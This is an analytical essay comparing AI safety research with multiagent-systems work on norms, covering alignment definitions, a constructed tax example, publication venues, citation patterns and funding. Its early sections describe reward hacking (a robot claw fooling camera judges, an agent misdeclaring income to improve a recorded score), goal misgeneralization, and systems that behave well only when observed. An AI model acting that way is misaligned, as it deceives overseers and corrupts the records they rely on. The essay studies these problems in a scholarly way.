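A safety researcher starts with a system whose goals nobody wrote down. Developers choose a training objective, adjust a neural network until it scores well, and then have to find out what the network has learned to pursue. Ngo and colleagues define the alignment problem as how to make sure that an AI system's goals suit human values or interests, rather than being goals nobody wanted it to have. *AI Alignment*, the survey by Ji and colleagues, describes alignment as making systems behave in line with "human intentions and values", and divides this aim into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. All four are properties of an AI system, not of a rule or a society.

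Safety researchers disagree on what a system should be aligned with. *Position* lists intentions, preferences, instructions and values as proposed targets. It chooses values, and explains that a system aligned with them does what people morally ought to do, "as defined by individuals or society". Researchers who study norms would have little trouble accepting that goal, but they would differ from safety researchers on where to look for success.

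Training can go wrong in two places. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) uses the term outer alignment for agreement between the training objective and human values, and inner alignment for agreement between the training objective and what the system does in operation. Ngo and colleagues describe a failure of outer alignment in which people trained a simulated robot claw to grab a ball by judging its attempts on camera. The claw learned to position itself between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the judges rewarded it.

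Inner failures are harder to picture because the objective itself may be good. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so we can't tell from the reward which one the agent has learned. The difference appears only in a new maze with a blue door and red objects that are not doors. There, a robustly aligned agent goes to the blue door, while a "pseudo-aligned" agent, which matched the objective only in the training mazes, heads for the red objects.

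Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which this happened. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so every key was worth having. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected keys competently, although it could no longer use most of them. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from capability misgeneralization, in which a system acts incompetently in new circumstances. Teaching an agent to predict the results of its actions more accurately should reduce incompetence, but if the agent plans towards the wrong goal, better predictions may only help it reach that goal.

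The maze also complicates a claim Russell made to Quanta Magazine in 2015. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, a program that taught itself to play Atari games, could never change its goal of raising the score. He thought it would be harder to prove that a machine able to act in the real world would never tamper with the score display. Both proofs depend on the program's goal being the score. The 2019 paper adds the possibility that a network trained on the score has learned to pursue something else that happened to coincide with a high score during training.

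Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, try to make the safety question measurable. They define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for training. The gap can disappear in a few domains, such as proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker tests exactly what people want. In more typical domains, such as driving, the gap remains. Developers can train a car to imitate human drivers, but many people roll through stop signs, and a model can improve its average imitation by predicting routine trips more accurately while getting worse at rare hazards.

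They propose replacing the single proxy with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement combines a loss function (a measure of how badly the system does), a range of situations where it applies, and a threshold for acceptable loss. One requirement might cover stop signs and another might cover collisions in dangerous situations. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average penalty for violations across all requirements minus the average penalty on the training requirements. A large positive gap means success in training was misleading. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also did well in training, since a system that fails everywhere also has a small gap.

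Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing their simplest method needs. By their formula, estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 test examples. These guarantees hold only for the population of requirements that the testers draw from. If that population omits something people care about, the test will not reveal the omission. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose faithful requirements.

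### One tax, two questions

A constructed example shows how the two questions can have different answers. Two agents start with nothing and earn 100 and 50. The value is equality, and the score for each transition is the increase in the wealth gap divided by −100. Payday is the only transition, so its score is also the degree of alignment.

Without any norm, the gap grows from 0 to 50 and the score is −0.5. A 20% tax whose proceeds the agents share equally collects 20 from one agent and 10 from the other, then pays 15 back to each, which leaves them with 95 and 55. The gap is now 40 and the score is −0.4, so the tax has a relative alignment of +0.1 compared with no tax.

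Suppose next the richer agent declares only 50. The tax collects 10 from each agent and pays 10 back to each, so nobody's wealth changes. Both agents have 50 on record.

| Case | Wealth on record | Real wealth | Recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 and 50 | 100 and 50 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax, honest declarations | 95 and 55 | 95 and 55 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tax, richer agent declares 50 | 50 and 50 | 100 and 50 | 0 | −0.5 |

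The norm designer wants to know whether the tax is better than no tax. If everybody is honest, the tax raises the score from −0.5 to −0.4, so its relative alignment is +0.1. The safety researcher wants to know whether the agent is doing what people intended, and so compares the recorded score of 0 with the true score of −0.5. The recorded score is the best in the table, although the tax has changed nothing. Relative alignment computed from the records would be +0.5, five times its value in the honest case.

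The richer agent's reason for lying also matters. If it wants money, it is an ordinary tax cheat, and it gains 5 by lying because it keeps 100 instead of 95. Norms researchers already have an answer to this in enforcement. If inspectors check one declaration in ten, a fine of more than 50 makes cheating unprofitable on average.

But suppose developers had trained the agent by rewarding it for recorded equality. It would have no interest in money, but it would still declare 50, because a recorded gap of 0 scores better than a recorded gap of 40. This is reward hacking. The fine would not deter it, since taking money from the richer of the two narrows the gap and so improves the score.

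Or suppose the agent was trained where employers reported every salary to the tax office. It could reduce the recorded gap only by giving money to the poorer agent, which also reduced the real gap. As with the red doors, nothing in that setting could show which gap the agent had learned to reduce. The developers would find out when someone first paid it in cash, because that income could go unreported.

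### How the framings differ

The two fields first disagree about what is to be aligned. Osman observes that work on single agents tends to examine how they make decisions, while work on multiagent systems examines their norms. Sierra and colleagues argue that because norms govern behaviour, they dictate how well a system is aligned. A safety researcher would question that premise, because the agents they worry about may not follow the norms, or may follow them only when observed. Sierra and colleagues allow for agents whose values differ from those of their society, but their measure assesses the norms, and a good norm can score highly even if everyone subject to it is selfish.

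Both fields need people to supply the values, but they collect them differently. Noriega and Plaza discuss online systems in which people and software interact, such as one that coordinates a city's human drivers and self-driving cars. The owner, the builder and the users first agree on labels such as "safety" and "sustainability". They then define each label in measurable terms, for example safety as the number and severity of accidents, and choose norms and other devices to promote each value. If they cannot agree on the labels, they may have to abandon the project. The process is slow and political, and it produces a written list that anybody can dispute.

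Even when a value is named explicitly, someone still has to decide how to measure it. Sierra and colleagues try four formulas for an agent's preferences about "equality", and the best tax depends on which one they use. When one player always cooperates and the other chooses at random, the rising tax ranks first if the first player wants the totals to be as equal as possible. It ranks last under the formula that counts only that player's own gain, though they list that formula under equality too. Osman's group wants to learn such formulas from the people concerned. They are asking doctors at a hospital in Barcelona to mark which of four principles of medical ethics an action promotes or demotes in sample patient cases, and an algorithm will search for the formulas that best match the doctors' answers. Russell also wants robots to learn people's preferences, but he would have them remain uncertain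 about what they had learned.

When developers train a language model on human feedback, whatever it learns about human values ends up spread over its weights, usually with no comparable list of formulas. Ngo and colleagues point out that human feedback rewards a model for *appearing* harmless and ethical, which is the tax example on a larger scale. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua come closer to norm design than the other safety authors in that they would have developers write down many specific requirements. One of these, that cars stop fully at stop signs, is also a traffic norm. They use it to test whether one car has learned to behave properly, whereas a norm designer would ask how the rule affects traffic.

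Noriega and Plaza describe online systems that cannot see how their participants make decisions, so researchers in both fields work with black boxes. The fields differ in how much the people in charge can observe from outside. In Noriega and Plaza's setting, all activity goes through the system's interface, and the system determines who may enter and what each participant can do at any moment, so a designer can manage without knowing why an agent acts as it does. Safety researchers cannot count on a complete record of what an agent does. Ngo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to become better at recognising which behaviour their supervisors look for. Such a system could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw in its training only where it predicts nobody will notice.

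Noriega and Plaza treat the individual agent as a separate setting, where they aim to make the black box between perception and action transparent. Here too they start from a different place than safety research does. They imagine designers who build values into an agent's decision making, along with components such as beliefs, needs and personality. They allow for agents that learn, but mostly they ask how to construct the right decision model. A safety researcher examining a trained network has to discover what decision model it already contains, and it may not contain anything that orderly.

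The fields also count different things as failure. For a norm designer, a norm fails if its alignment is negative or if another norm does better. Noriega and Plaza would also ask whether the results justified the means and whether the people involved are satisfied. Sierra and colleagues average the scores of all transitions, so small improvements can hide a disaster. If 99 transitions each score +0.1 and one scores −1, the worst possible, the degree of alignment is still about +0.09. They acknowledge that designers could give some states or transitions more weight, but their basic formula treats all alike.

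Safety researchers tend to care most about that one transition. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework, a system that has satisfied one requirement gains nothing from exceeding it, so smooth driving on wide roads cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian. Researchers on norms could adopt this way of scoring without giving up anything else in their model. They would find it harder to adopt safety researchers' other test, whether a system that behaves well now would also behave well in untried circumstances. The agents subject to a norm may have hidden goals that surface later, though the norm itself has none.

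Some work does not fit neatly into either framing. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) cites Russell and studies how a single agent learns from rewards, as a safety paper might. But it aims at "normative alignment", which it treats as a well-defined part of value alignment. An agent is normatively aligned if it conforms to what a particular group of people expects. The paper's agent receives one reward for its task and another for normal behaviour, so that the task's designer need not think about values. In the tax example, the agent would receive one reward for earning money and another for acting as an honest taxpayer would. Its developers would still have to find out whether it had learned to be honest or only to produce declarations that look honest.

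## How do conferences, journals and online forums separate the two readerships?

Researchers mostly hear about new work through the conferences they attend, the journals they follow and the websites they check, and the two fields use different ones. Most of the work in both fields is free to read online, so each group has access to the other's papers.

### Where research on norms appears

AAMAS formed from a merger of three conferences on agents and first met in Bologna in 2002. It sorts submissions into eleven subject areas, one of which is COINE (coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics). According to AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), reviewers assessed 1,359 submissions for the 2026 conference in Paphos, Cyprus, and accepted 338 as full papers and 193 as two-page extended abstracts. The chairs give the full-paper acceptance rate as 25.5 percent, although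 338 out of 1,359 is 24.9 percent. AAMAS (2026) also reports more than 950 participants, the most in its history, and about 50 percent more submissions than in any earlier year.

Research on norms is a small part of this. COINE received 53 submissions, the second fewest of any area, while the area on learning received 385. COINE accepted 25 percent of its submissions, about 13, as full papers. The total for research on norms is a little higher because some of it appears elsewhere in the programme. For example, Ajmeri and colleagues published their 2026 paper in the Blue Sky Ideas track, which is for long-term and controversial ideas and accepted 17 of 129 submissions.

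Many results first appear at a workshop. The COINE workshops, called COIN before the organisers added ethics, usually meet alongside AAMAS. In 2016 they also met at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Springer published revised papers from both meetings in one volume. The VALE workshops on value engineering were also held at the European conference, in 2023 and 2024. An author may later expand a conference paper into a journal article. AAMAS will invite longer versions of some of its best-reviewed papers, according to its *Submission Instructions*, and the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (JAAMAS) is one destination. Montes and Sierra published their work on tax rules in JAIR, a free online journal that covers all of artificial intelligence, where a safety researcher could in principle come across it.

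### Where safety research appears

AI safety researchers who want peer review mostly submit to the three big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52 percent). Its acceptance rate is about the same as that of AAMAS, but it publishes almost sixteen times as many papers.

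At twenty minutes per paper, reading every COINE paper from 2026 would take an afternoon, while reading every accepted NeurIPS paper would take 44 forty-hour weeks. Nobody reads every NeurIPS paper, so its readers depend on search engines, colleagues and other people's recommendations to find papers.

In AI safety, many of those recommendations come from online forums. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They open with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and spends spare time on research papers posted to the community's forums. They list four places where the community forms its shared views: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online forums together with career advice. They chose to leave out neighbouring communities,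 so their study explains more about how safety researchers come to read the same things than about what they miss.

The best attempt to measure how much alignment research is on the forums is *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the preprint server where researchers in both fields can post papers without peer review. Three quarters of these items were on the forum. They then used a classifier, a program that sorts texts by topic, to find another 4,621 relevant papers on arXiv, which lowered the forum's share to about 29 percent. The 75 percent figure is closer to the share for people who identified with alignment, while the 29 percent figure also covers other work relevant to them. Both figures count a short post the same as a long paper, and they are now four years old.

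A few people wrote a large share of the alignment literature. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, which Kirchner's group posted on the Alignment Forum as a shorter version of its study, shows six researchers with more than 60 articles each. A newcomer could learn much of the field's thinking by following a handful of forum accounts, but couldn't do that with so few authors at NeurIPS.

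Laboratories also publish reports on their own websites, as OpenAI did when it released its first GPT model in 2018. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

### Two ideas from the spring of 2019

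In March 2019 Paul Christiano posted "What failure looks like" on the Alignment Forum. He worried, among other things, that machine learning would make societies much better at hitting measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, than at getting what they want, such as less crime. The post did not go through a conference or journal. Anyone could read it that day, and members could argue with it in the comments. Kirchner and colleagues cited it in their preprint three years later.

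Two months after Christiano's post, Sierra and colleagues presented their method for scoring norms in Montréal. A library record lists their paper, "Value alignment: a formal approach", under the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Agents Workshop at AAMAS 2019. The audience had travelled to a conference on agents and chosen that workshop.

By November 2020, Montes and Sierra (2020) had put a follow-up paper on arXiv. It summarised the scoring method and added "value equilibria", a game-theoretic idea modelled on the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Springer published it in 2021 in a volume from the TAILOR workshop. The original paper was not on arXiv for another eleven months. Sierra and colleagues posted it on 18 October 2021, about two years and five months after its own workshop.

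The delay also led the library to list the paper as a 2021 working paper, so anyone counting papers by year would probably date it two years late.

Christiano's post almost immediately reached the people who already cared about his question. The workshop paper took much longer to become easy to find, and Sierra's own group built on it in the meantime. A norms researcher in 2019 had no more reason to check the Alignment Forum than Christiano had to attend the workshop in Montréal, so forums are not simply better.

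### Reviewers ask for the work they know

The AAMAS (2025) call for papers lists "understanding and appropriate referencing of the state of the art" among the criteria reviewers will consider. The call does not specify a field, so reviewers are likely to think of their own, and the conference encourages authors to do the same. The copy of the call in MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a page on a website that lists academic conferences, advises newcomers to consult the proceedings of earlier AAMAS conferences.

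The pool of reviewers changes slowly. In 2026 the programme committee had 46 area chairs, 113 senior members and more than 800 regular members. Nobody may hold a senior role for more than two years in a row, but many senior colleagues agreed to serve as regular members. This rotation spreads power but probably brings in few outsiders. Such a committee might well object to a paper on value alignment that ignored fellow norms researchers, but it might not object to one that ignored experiments on language models, at least outside the new area for generative and agentic AI.

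The NeurIPS chairs write that reviewers may not be qualified for new topics, because the conference keeps widening and the relevant experts are still forming communities. In 2025 they needed 20,518 reviewers. They relied less on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review, because some people had abused it, and more on automatic matching by OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Such systems typically compare a submission with the reviewers' own papers. If few reviewers have written about norms, a paper on norm enforcement will go to people who work on something else, and they can't ask for citations to literature they have never seen.

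This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't directly show that reviewers have kept the two fields apart. AAMAS now publishes the reviews of accepted papers on OpenReview, and these may provide direct evidence. Somebody could list every work that COINE reviewers asked authors to add and count how many are about AI safety. The count would miss rejected papers, where a complaint about missing references may have mattered most. Authors have little reason to resist requests to add references, since these don't count towards the eight-page limit.

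### Searching with other people's words

A safety researcher who wants to stop an agent from deleting files might search for "guardrails" or "sandboxing". Norms researchers call this "regimentation", a term few people outside the field would think to search for. Likewise, someone looking for work on sanctions and violations is unlikely to find a paper that uses the term "misbehaviour detection" for the same problem.

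Even a careful search on a topic with a shared name misses many relevant papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a systematic review, found 128 papers through its search and first screening. The reviewers then inspected 75 more works from those papers' bibliographies and judged 44 of them relevant. The search had therefore missed about a quarter of the resulting 172 papers. That share may overstate the problem, because a second screening cut the 172 papers to 85 and may have removed some of the 44.

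Reviewers usually make up for a bad search by following references, but this leads them to the other field only if someone has already cited work there. A reviewer who started from the five papers on norms counted earlier would find plenty of other work on norms and very little on safety. The 2025 review also followed only one round of references to keep its scope manageable, so it left out works two citations away from the starting papers.

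Some reviews exclude a field through their choice of venues. *Position*, a survey of how researchers align AI with people, started from 34,190 papers in three databases. It covered conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, plus arXiv and two ethics conferences. It left out AAMAS, JAIR and all conference workshops. One of the three databases, the ACM Digital Library, holds AAMAS papers, so the survey could easily have included them.

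Differences in vocabulary explain less of the separation where both fields use the same phrase. Sierra and colleagues' title begins with "value alignment", so a search for those words on arXiv should have found the paper since October 2021. A researcher who browses arXiv instead might still miss it, because arXiv sorts new papers into subject categories and many people look at only one or two. Sierra and colleagues filed theirs under artificial intelligence, while Montes and Sierra filed the follow-up under multiagent systems. Someone who follows only the machine-learning category would miss both, unless the papers were also listed there.

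### Citing a forum post

A forum post has no peer review or page numbers, and its author can edit it after somebody has cited it. A journal reviewer might reasonably object to a key claim that rests on such a post. This matters because some researchers publish mainly on forums. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, mentioned in the LessWrong essay *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the researchers regarded the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research.

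The gap is probably widest on value alignment, the topic the two fields share. When Kirchner and colleagues used software to group alignment writing by content, the "value alignment" work tended to be on the forum. A norms researcher who searched only journals and conference proceedings would therefore have missed much of what safety researchers had written on the topic.

Kirchner's group dealt with the citation problem by publishing both a forum post and an arXiv manuscript. In the post, they ask anyone who uses the dataset to cite the manuscript. Authors who publish both ways lose nothing on the forum and gain a version that a journal will accept more readily. Christiano's post, by contrast, has to be cited in a journal as a web page.

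The difficulty of citing forum posts can't be the whole explanation, though. Sierra and colleagues cite two works from the web, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and a set of ethics guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE, so they had no objection in principle to web sources. Much of the safety literature that norms researchers leave out was also never confined to forums. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, absent from all five reference lists, has been on arXiv since 2016. The difficulty of citing forum posts should matter most for ideas that stayed on forums, and it does little to explain why norms researchers overlook safety papers in ordinary formats.

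Forum readers' expectations can put them off academic papers. When someone shared the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's paper on LessWrong, the post drew three comments. One reader complained that the text came in large blocks and that the main point was hard to find. The person who had shared it replied that it wasn't their paper. The third comment suggested minor changes to the formatting of papers on the site. One thread proves little, but this was a discouraging reception for a study of the readers' own community.

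### What happens at shared conferences?

If separate venues were the main cause of the gap, papers from the two fields should cite each other more at conferences open to both. Two such conferences are AAAI, the general conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Nobody seems to have counted citations between norms and safety papers at either, so the evidence is indirect.

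Researchers on agents do submit to AAAI. AAMAS's *Third Call for Contributions to the Special Tracks* invites papers that AAAI rejected, provided they are relevant to AAMAS and every reviewer gave at least a "weak reject". In 2026 the track received 37 such papers and accepted 19. They covered all the subjects of AAMAS, so perhaps only one or two were about norms. Work meant for a wider audience can therefore end up in a specialist venue. AAAI's reviewers, who may have included safety researchers, saw these papers, but the proceedings they appeared in are read mainly by people who work on agents.

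AIES looks like better common ground, since Serramià and colleagues have published there. But *Position* describes AIES as an important venue for AI ethics research, and consulted it for that reason. Norms papers and safety papers at AIES may both reach readers who are mainly interested in fairness and accountability.

Researchers can apparently attend the same conferences for years without working together. The best evidence comes from a different pair of fields, safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller took their papers on both from the same twelve conferences, and most co-authorship links stayed within one field. Norms and safety researchers might work together more, but I expect they would need a specific reason to read each other's papers, such as a workshop or a joint project.

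Conference organisers can create such reasons. Both AAMAS and NeurIPS invite researchers to present their journal articles. AAMAS takes these from JAAMAS. NeurIPS (2026) says its journal track aims to strengthen the link between machine learning and statistics. It chose 88 papers this year, 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. None came from JAIR, though a similar arrangement for JAIR is not hard to imagine. A workshop is another possibility, but NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, and "fitness for NeurIPS" was one of the criteria.

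Norms researchers have read some safety work published outside both fields' conferences and journals. Some of them cite Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. The 2017 essay that Sierra and colleagues cite appeared in a collection from OpenMind, a publishing project of the Spanish bank BBVA.

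## How far do geography and funding explain the separation?

Geography explains little of the separation. Norms researchers in Barcelona cite colleagues in New Zealand, and many safety researchers work in the same countries as norms researchers. Funding is a more plausible explanation because the two fields have different funders, but most of the evidence that funding affects what researchers cite is circumstantial.

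### Who wrote the papers and who paid

The five norms papers counted earlier come from nine institutions, and all five name their funders. Project names are in brackets.

| Paper | Institutions | Countries | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra and colleagues | IIIA-CSIC | Spain | RecerCaixa (AppPhil), Spanish government (CIMBVAL), EU (WeNet) |
| Montes and Sierra | IIIA-CSIC | Spain | The same three, plus EU (TAILOR) |
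| Osman and d'Inverno | IIIA-CSIC; Goldsmiths, University of London | Spain, UK | EU (VALAWAI), Spanish government (VAE, Rhymas) |
| Osman | IIIA-CSIC | Spain | EU (VALAWAI), Spanish government (VAE, Rhymas) |
| Ajmeri and colleagues | Bristol, Bath, Utrecht, TU Delft, University College Dublin, Mines Saint-Étienne, North Carolina State | UK, Netherlands, Ireland, France, US | UK Research and Innovation, Dutch education ministry (Hybrid Intelligence Center), French and São Paulo research agencies, US National Science Foundation |

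Almost all of this money is public. The exception is RecerCaixa, a philanthropic programme through which the foundation of the bank "la Caixa" supported research at Catalan universities.

The first two papers share three projects, and the next two acknowledge identical projects, so we can't separate the effect of these funders from the habits of the Barcelona group. In the fifth paper, the grants belong to individual authors. For example, Singh thanks the National Science Foundation, and Ajmeri and De Vos thank UK Research and Innovation. The paper began at a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on policy in sociotechnical systems, so it's doubtful that any of these funders chose its subject.

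On the safety side, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 affiliations. Eighteen are universities: nine in Europe, eight in North America and one in Singapore. Three are large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), and most of the others are independent organisations concerned with AI risk, such as Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, published the paper as its first technical report. The table above includes no large AI companies or independent organisations concerned with AI risk.

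The survey *AI Alignment* is further evidence against a simple geographical split, with safety research in Berkeley and London and norms research in continental Europe. Its February 2024 version lists 24 authors, 16 of them at Peking University. The others with a listed affiliation are at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

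The two safety works list 22 universities between them and the norms papers list eight, with none in common. This is weak evidence of separation, because if both groups had drawn their universities at random from a pool of 200, the chance of no overlap would still be about 39 percent. The countries do overlap, since both groups include British universities, and Goldsmiths and University College London are only a few miles apart.

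### Two ways of paying for research

Horizon Europe, the European Union's current research programme, has about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. That total covers fields from cancer to agriculture, so it doesn't show how much goes to research on norms. The form of the grants matters more here. A typical collaborative project needs partners from at least three countries, who apply to a published call and promise a list of deliverables by set dates. WeNet, for example, was funded under a 2018 call for Future and Emerging Technologies.

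Osman describes applications that suit such a system. Besides working with Hospital del Mar, her group found that policies experts had classified as hostile to poor people led to more inequality in simulations. The group also wants to train firefighters in simulated emergencies, because fire departments in different places hold different values and new recruits bring their own. A public funder can easily explain to taxpayers why hospitals and fire departments matter. But Osman thanks her three projects together, without tying any application to a grant, so we can't say that a funder asked for these partners.

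The best-known philanthropic funder of AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In February 2025 it announced a call for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months. The British government funds safety work through the UK AI Security Institute, which started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. AI companies also employ safety researchers, who may never need to write a grant proposal.

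These sums aren't comparable with the Horizon Europe budget, since a call for one subject is much narrower than a programme for all of science. Applicants also have to justify their work differently. Someone applying to the Alignment Project has to explain how the work would help keep advanced AI systems under control, while an applicant for a European project on values in AI might have to explain how a hospital would use the results.

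The two fields' funding sources overlap somewhat, though. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports Singh, ran a programme on safe learning systems with money from Open Philanthropy. Hammond and colleagues list the NSF, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA among the possible funders of work on multi-agent risks.

### From a grant to a reference list

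The clearest documented link between funding and readership is TAILOR, an EU-funded network on trustworthy AI. It helped pay for Montes and Sierra's article on tax rules, and their earlier paper on value equilibria appeared in the proceedings of its workshop. The network therefore supplied both money and an audience, largely people in similar European projects. A philanthropic funder that runs workshops for its grantees would presumably have the same effect among AI safety researchers.

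References to policy documents also follow institutional lines. Osman and d'Inverno, whose work the EU partly funded, cite the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. *AI Alignment* cites OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher and describes the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. This fits the idea that researchers read what their funders and likely employers publish. But the AI Act is an obvious document for anyone in Europe to cite in a paper on AI and values, whoever funds it.

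Other mechanisms are plausible but inferred. A call for proposals on deceptive language models gives applicants a reason to read about them, and their later papers will probably cite what they read. Hiring could have a stronger effect. A doctoral student who hopes for a university post in multiagent systems needs papers at AAMAS, while one who hopes to join Anthropic would do better to publish experiments on language models. In fellowships, newcomers get reading lists as well as skills from established safety researchers. The acknowledgements in the five norms papers could not show an effect of hiring, because they list funding and would not mention people who were never hired.

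A rough comparison doesn't support the idea that particular funders matter much. The four Barcelona papers contain three safety references out of 134, or 2.2 percent. Work by Ajmeri and colleagues, who have different funders in several countries, contains two out of 78, or 2.6 percent. The counts are so small that they can only rule out a very large effect. The comparison also can't separate the effects of public and private funding, because both groups receive public money.

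A better test would follow norms researchers who apply for grants from a safety funder, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and compare those who win with those who narrowly miss out. If the winners start citing safety papers much more often than the others, funding probably caused the change. Comparing everyone who has a safety grant with everyone who doesn't would be misleading, because researchers who already read safety papers are more likely to apply.

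Hammond and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the gap, unrelated to funding. They write that safety researchers have neglected risks from groups of agents partly because such systems are still rare and partly because even a single agent poses many unsolved problems. If so, a funder offering money for research on norms ten years ago might have interested few safety researchers. Hammond and colleagues' own list of research directions now includes "Norms and Conventions" and "Institutions and Normative Infrastructure", so the safety charity that published it evidently considers the subject worthwhile.

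### North Carolina and New Zealand

Munindar Singh is the obvious American exception. He earned his doctorate in Texas in 1993 and is a professor at North Carolina State University. One of his main contributions was to distinguish social commitments, which one agent owes another, from psychological commitments, which are attitudes in an agent's mind. A social commitment is a norm, and others can check whether an agent has kept it without looking inside the agent.

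Singh works in the same country as the leading safety laboratories, but the one paper of his counted here cites no more safety research than papers from Barcelona do. It is a poor sample of American citation habits, because six of its seven authors work in Europe. It is better evidence that norms researchers collaborate across the Atlantic. Two of the authors based in Europe, Nirav Ajmeri and Pradeep Murukannaiah, were already publishing with Singh in 2018. A proper test would count the safety references in papers that Singh's group wrote entirely in the United States.

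Citations of Stephen Cranefield, of the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, are a cleaner test of whether distance matters. He studies how agents can identify norms and check whether others meet social expectations. Dunedin is almost on the opposite side of the world from Barcelona, yet four of the five norms papers cite him: Sierra and colleagues, Osman and d'Inverno, Osman, and Ajmeri and colleagues. He also co-edited the volume in which Osman's 2025 paper appeared.

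Some of these citations may owe something to European co-authors. Cranefield's most-cited paper in the Barcelona reference lists is "No Pizza for You", on agents that choose plans according to their values, which he wrote with Michael Winikoff, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum. Frank Dignum was an established norms researcher in the Netherlands. But Osman and d'Inverno also cite a 2011 article on social expectations that Cranefield and Winikoff wrote without European colleagues. Since researchers in Barcelona cite work from Dunedin, distance can't be what keeps safety papers from London out of their reference lists. Cranefield goes to the same workshops as they do and uses the same vocabulary, which seems to matter more than where he lives.

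### Does it help to share a building?

Oxford has had both kinds of researcher. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor whose textbook supplied this field's definition of an agent, co-wrote *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (2018) with Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and others. Nick Bostrom ran the university's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. The institute had its own offices, so the two men worked in different buildings.

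The best sign that proximity mattered is *Measuring Value Alignment*, an Oxford paper that cites both norms and safety research. But its acknowledgements make the effect less clear. They list Igor Krawczuk, Anders Sandberg, Matti Wilks and Clement Neo. Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute, and Krawczuk is one of Hammond's co-authors. The paper thanks nobody from Wooldridge's circle or the Barcelona group. Its norms references may have come from a search, which a researcher in any city could have done.

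The two fields had documented contact in London. In March 2021 the doctoral centre for Safe and Trusted AI, run by King's College London and Imperial College London, hosted a talk by the Barcelona researcher Serramià (2021), *Value-aligned norm selection*. He said his methods for choosing norms could be adapted to many other problems of ethical reasoning. That October he completed a thesis with the same title (Serramia Amoros, 2021), whose abstract presents it as a contribution to normative multiagent systems. Neither the talk's abstract nor the thesis abstract mentions AI safety.

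One talk is unlikely to change a nearly finished thesis. The talk may also have done less to bring the two fields together than the centre's name suggests, because the centre concentrates on symbolic methods, such as logic and formal verification. People trained in these methods have more in common with norms researchers than with people who train language models.

Bath gives somewhat better evidence. Marina De Vos, who studies how norms emerge and change, acknowledges a publicly funded doctoral centre there in accountable, responsible and transparent AI. She also co-wrote *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, which cites both Montes, Osman, Sierra and Noriega and a survey of AI safety by Juric and colleagues. De Vos and Ajmeri's other co-authors cited that review when they wrote about value-norm equilibrium. In this case, a norms researcher with public funding did read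 AI safety research, without a safety laboratory nearby.

A systematic study could start by comparing doctoral theses from the Safe and Trusted AI centre with theses on similar subjects from departments without such a centre, counting how often each group cites both literatures. Theses are a practical place to start because British centres of this kind admit whole cohorts of students, whose theses are usually public.

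## What does AI safety research miss by ignoring work on norms?

Safety researchers mainly miss methods for governing agents they can't inspect or retrain. For example, the host of an online marketplace may deal with agents from a hundred companies, each running a model the host has never seen. Because the host usually can't see inside those agents, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) proposes promoting human values through the rules, which the host controls.

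Interpretability and training on human feedback, two of the main safety methods, require access to the model. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have that access to their own models, so the argument for norms is weaker there than on a platform that anyone's agent can join.

### Searching for the best tax rules

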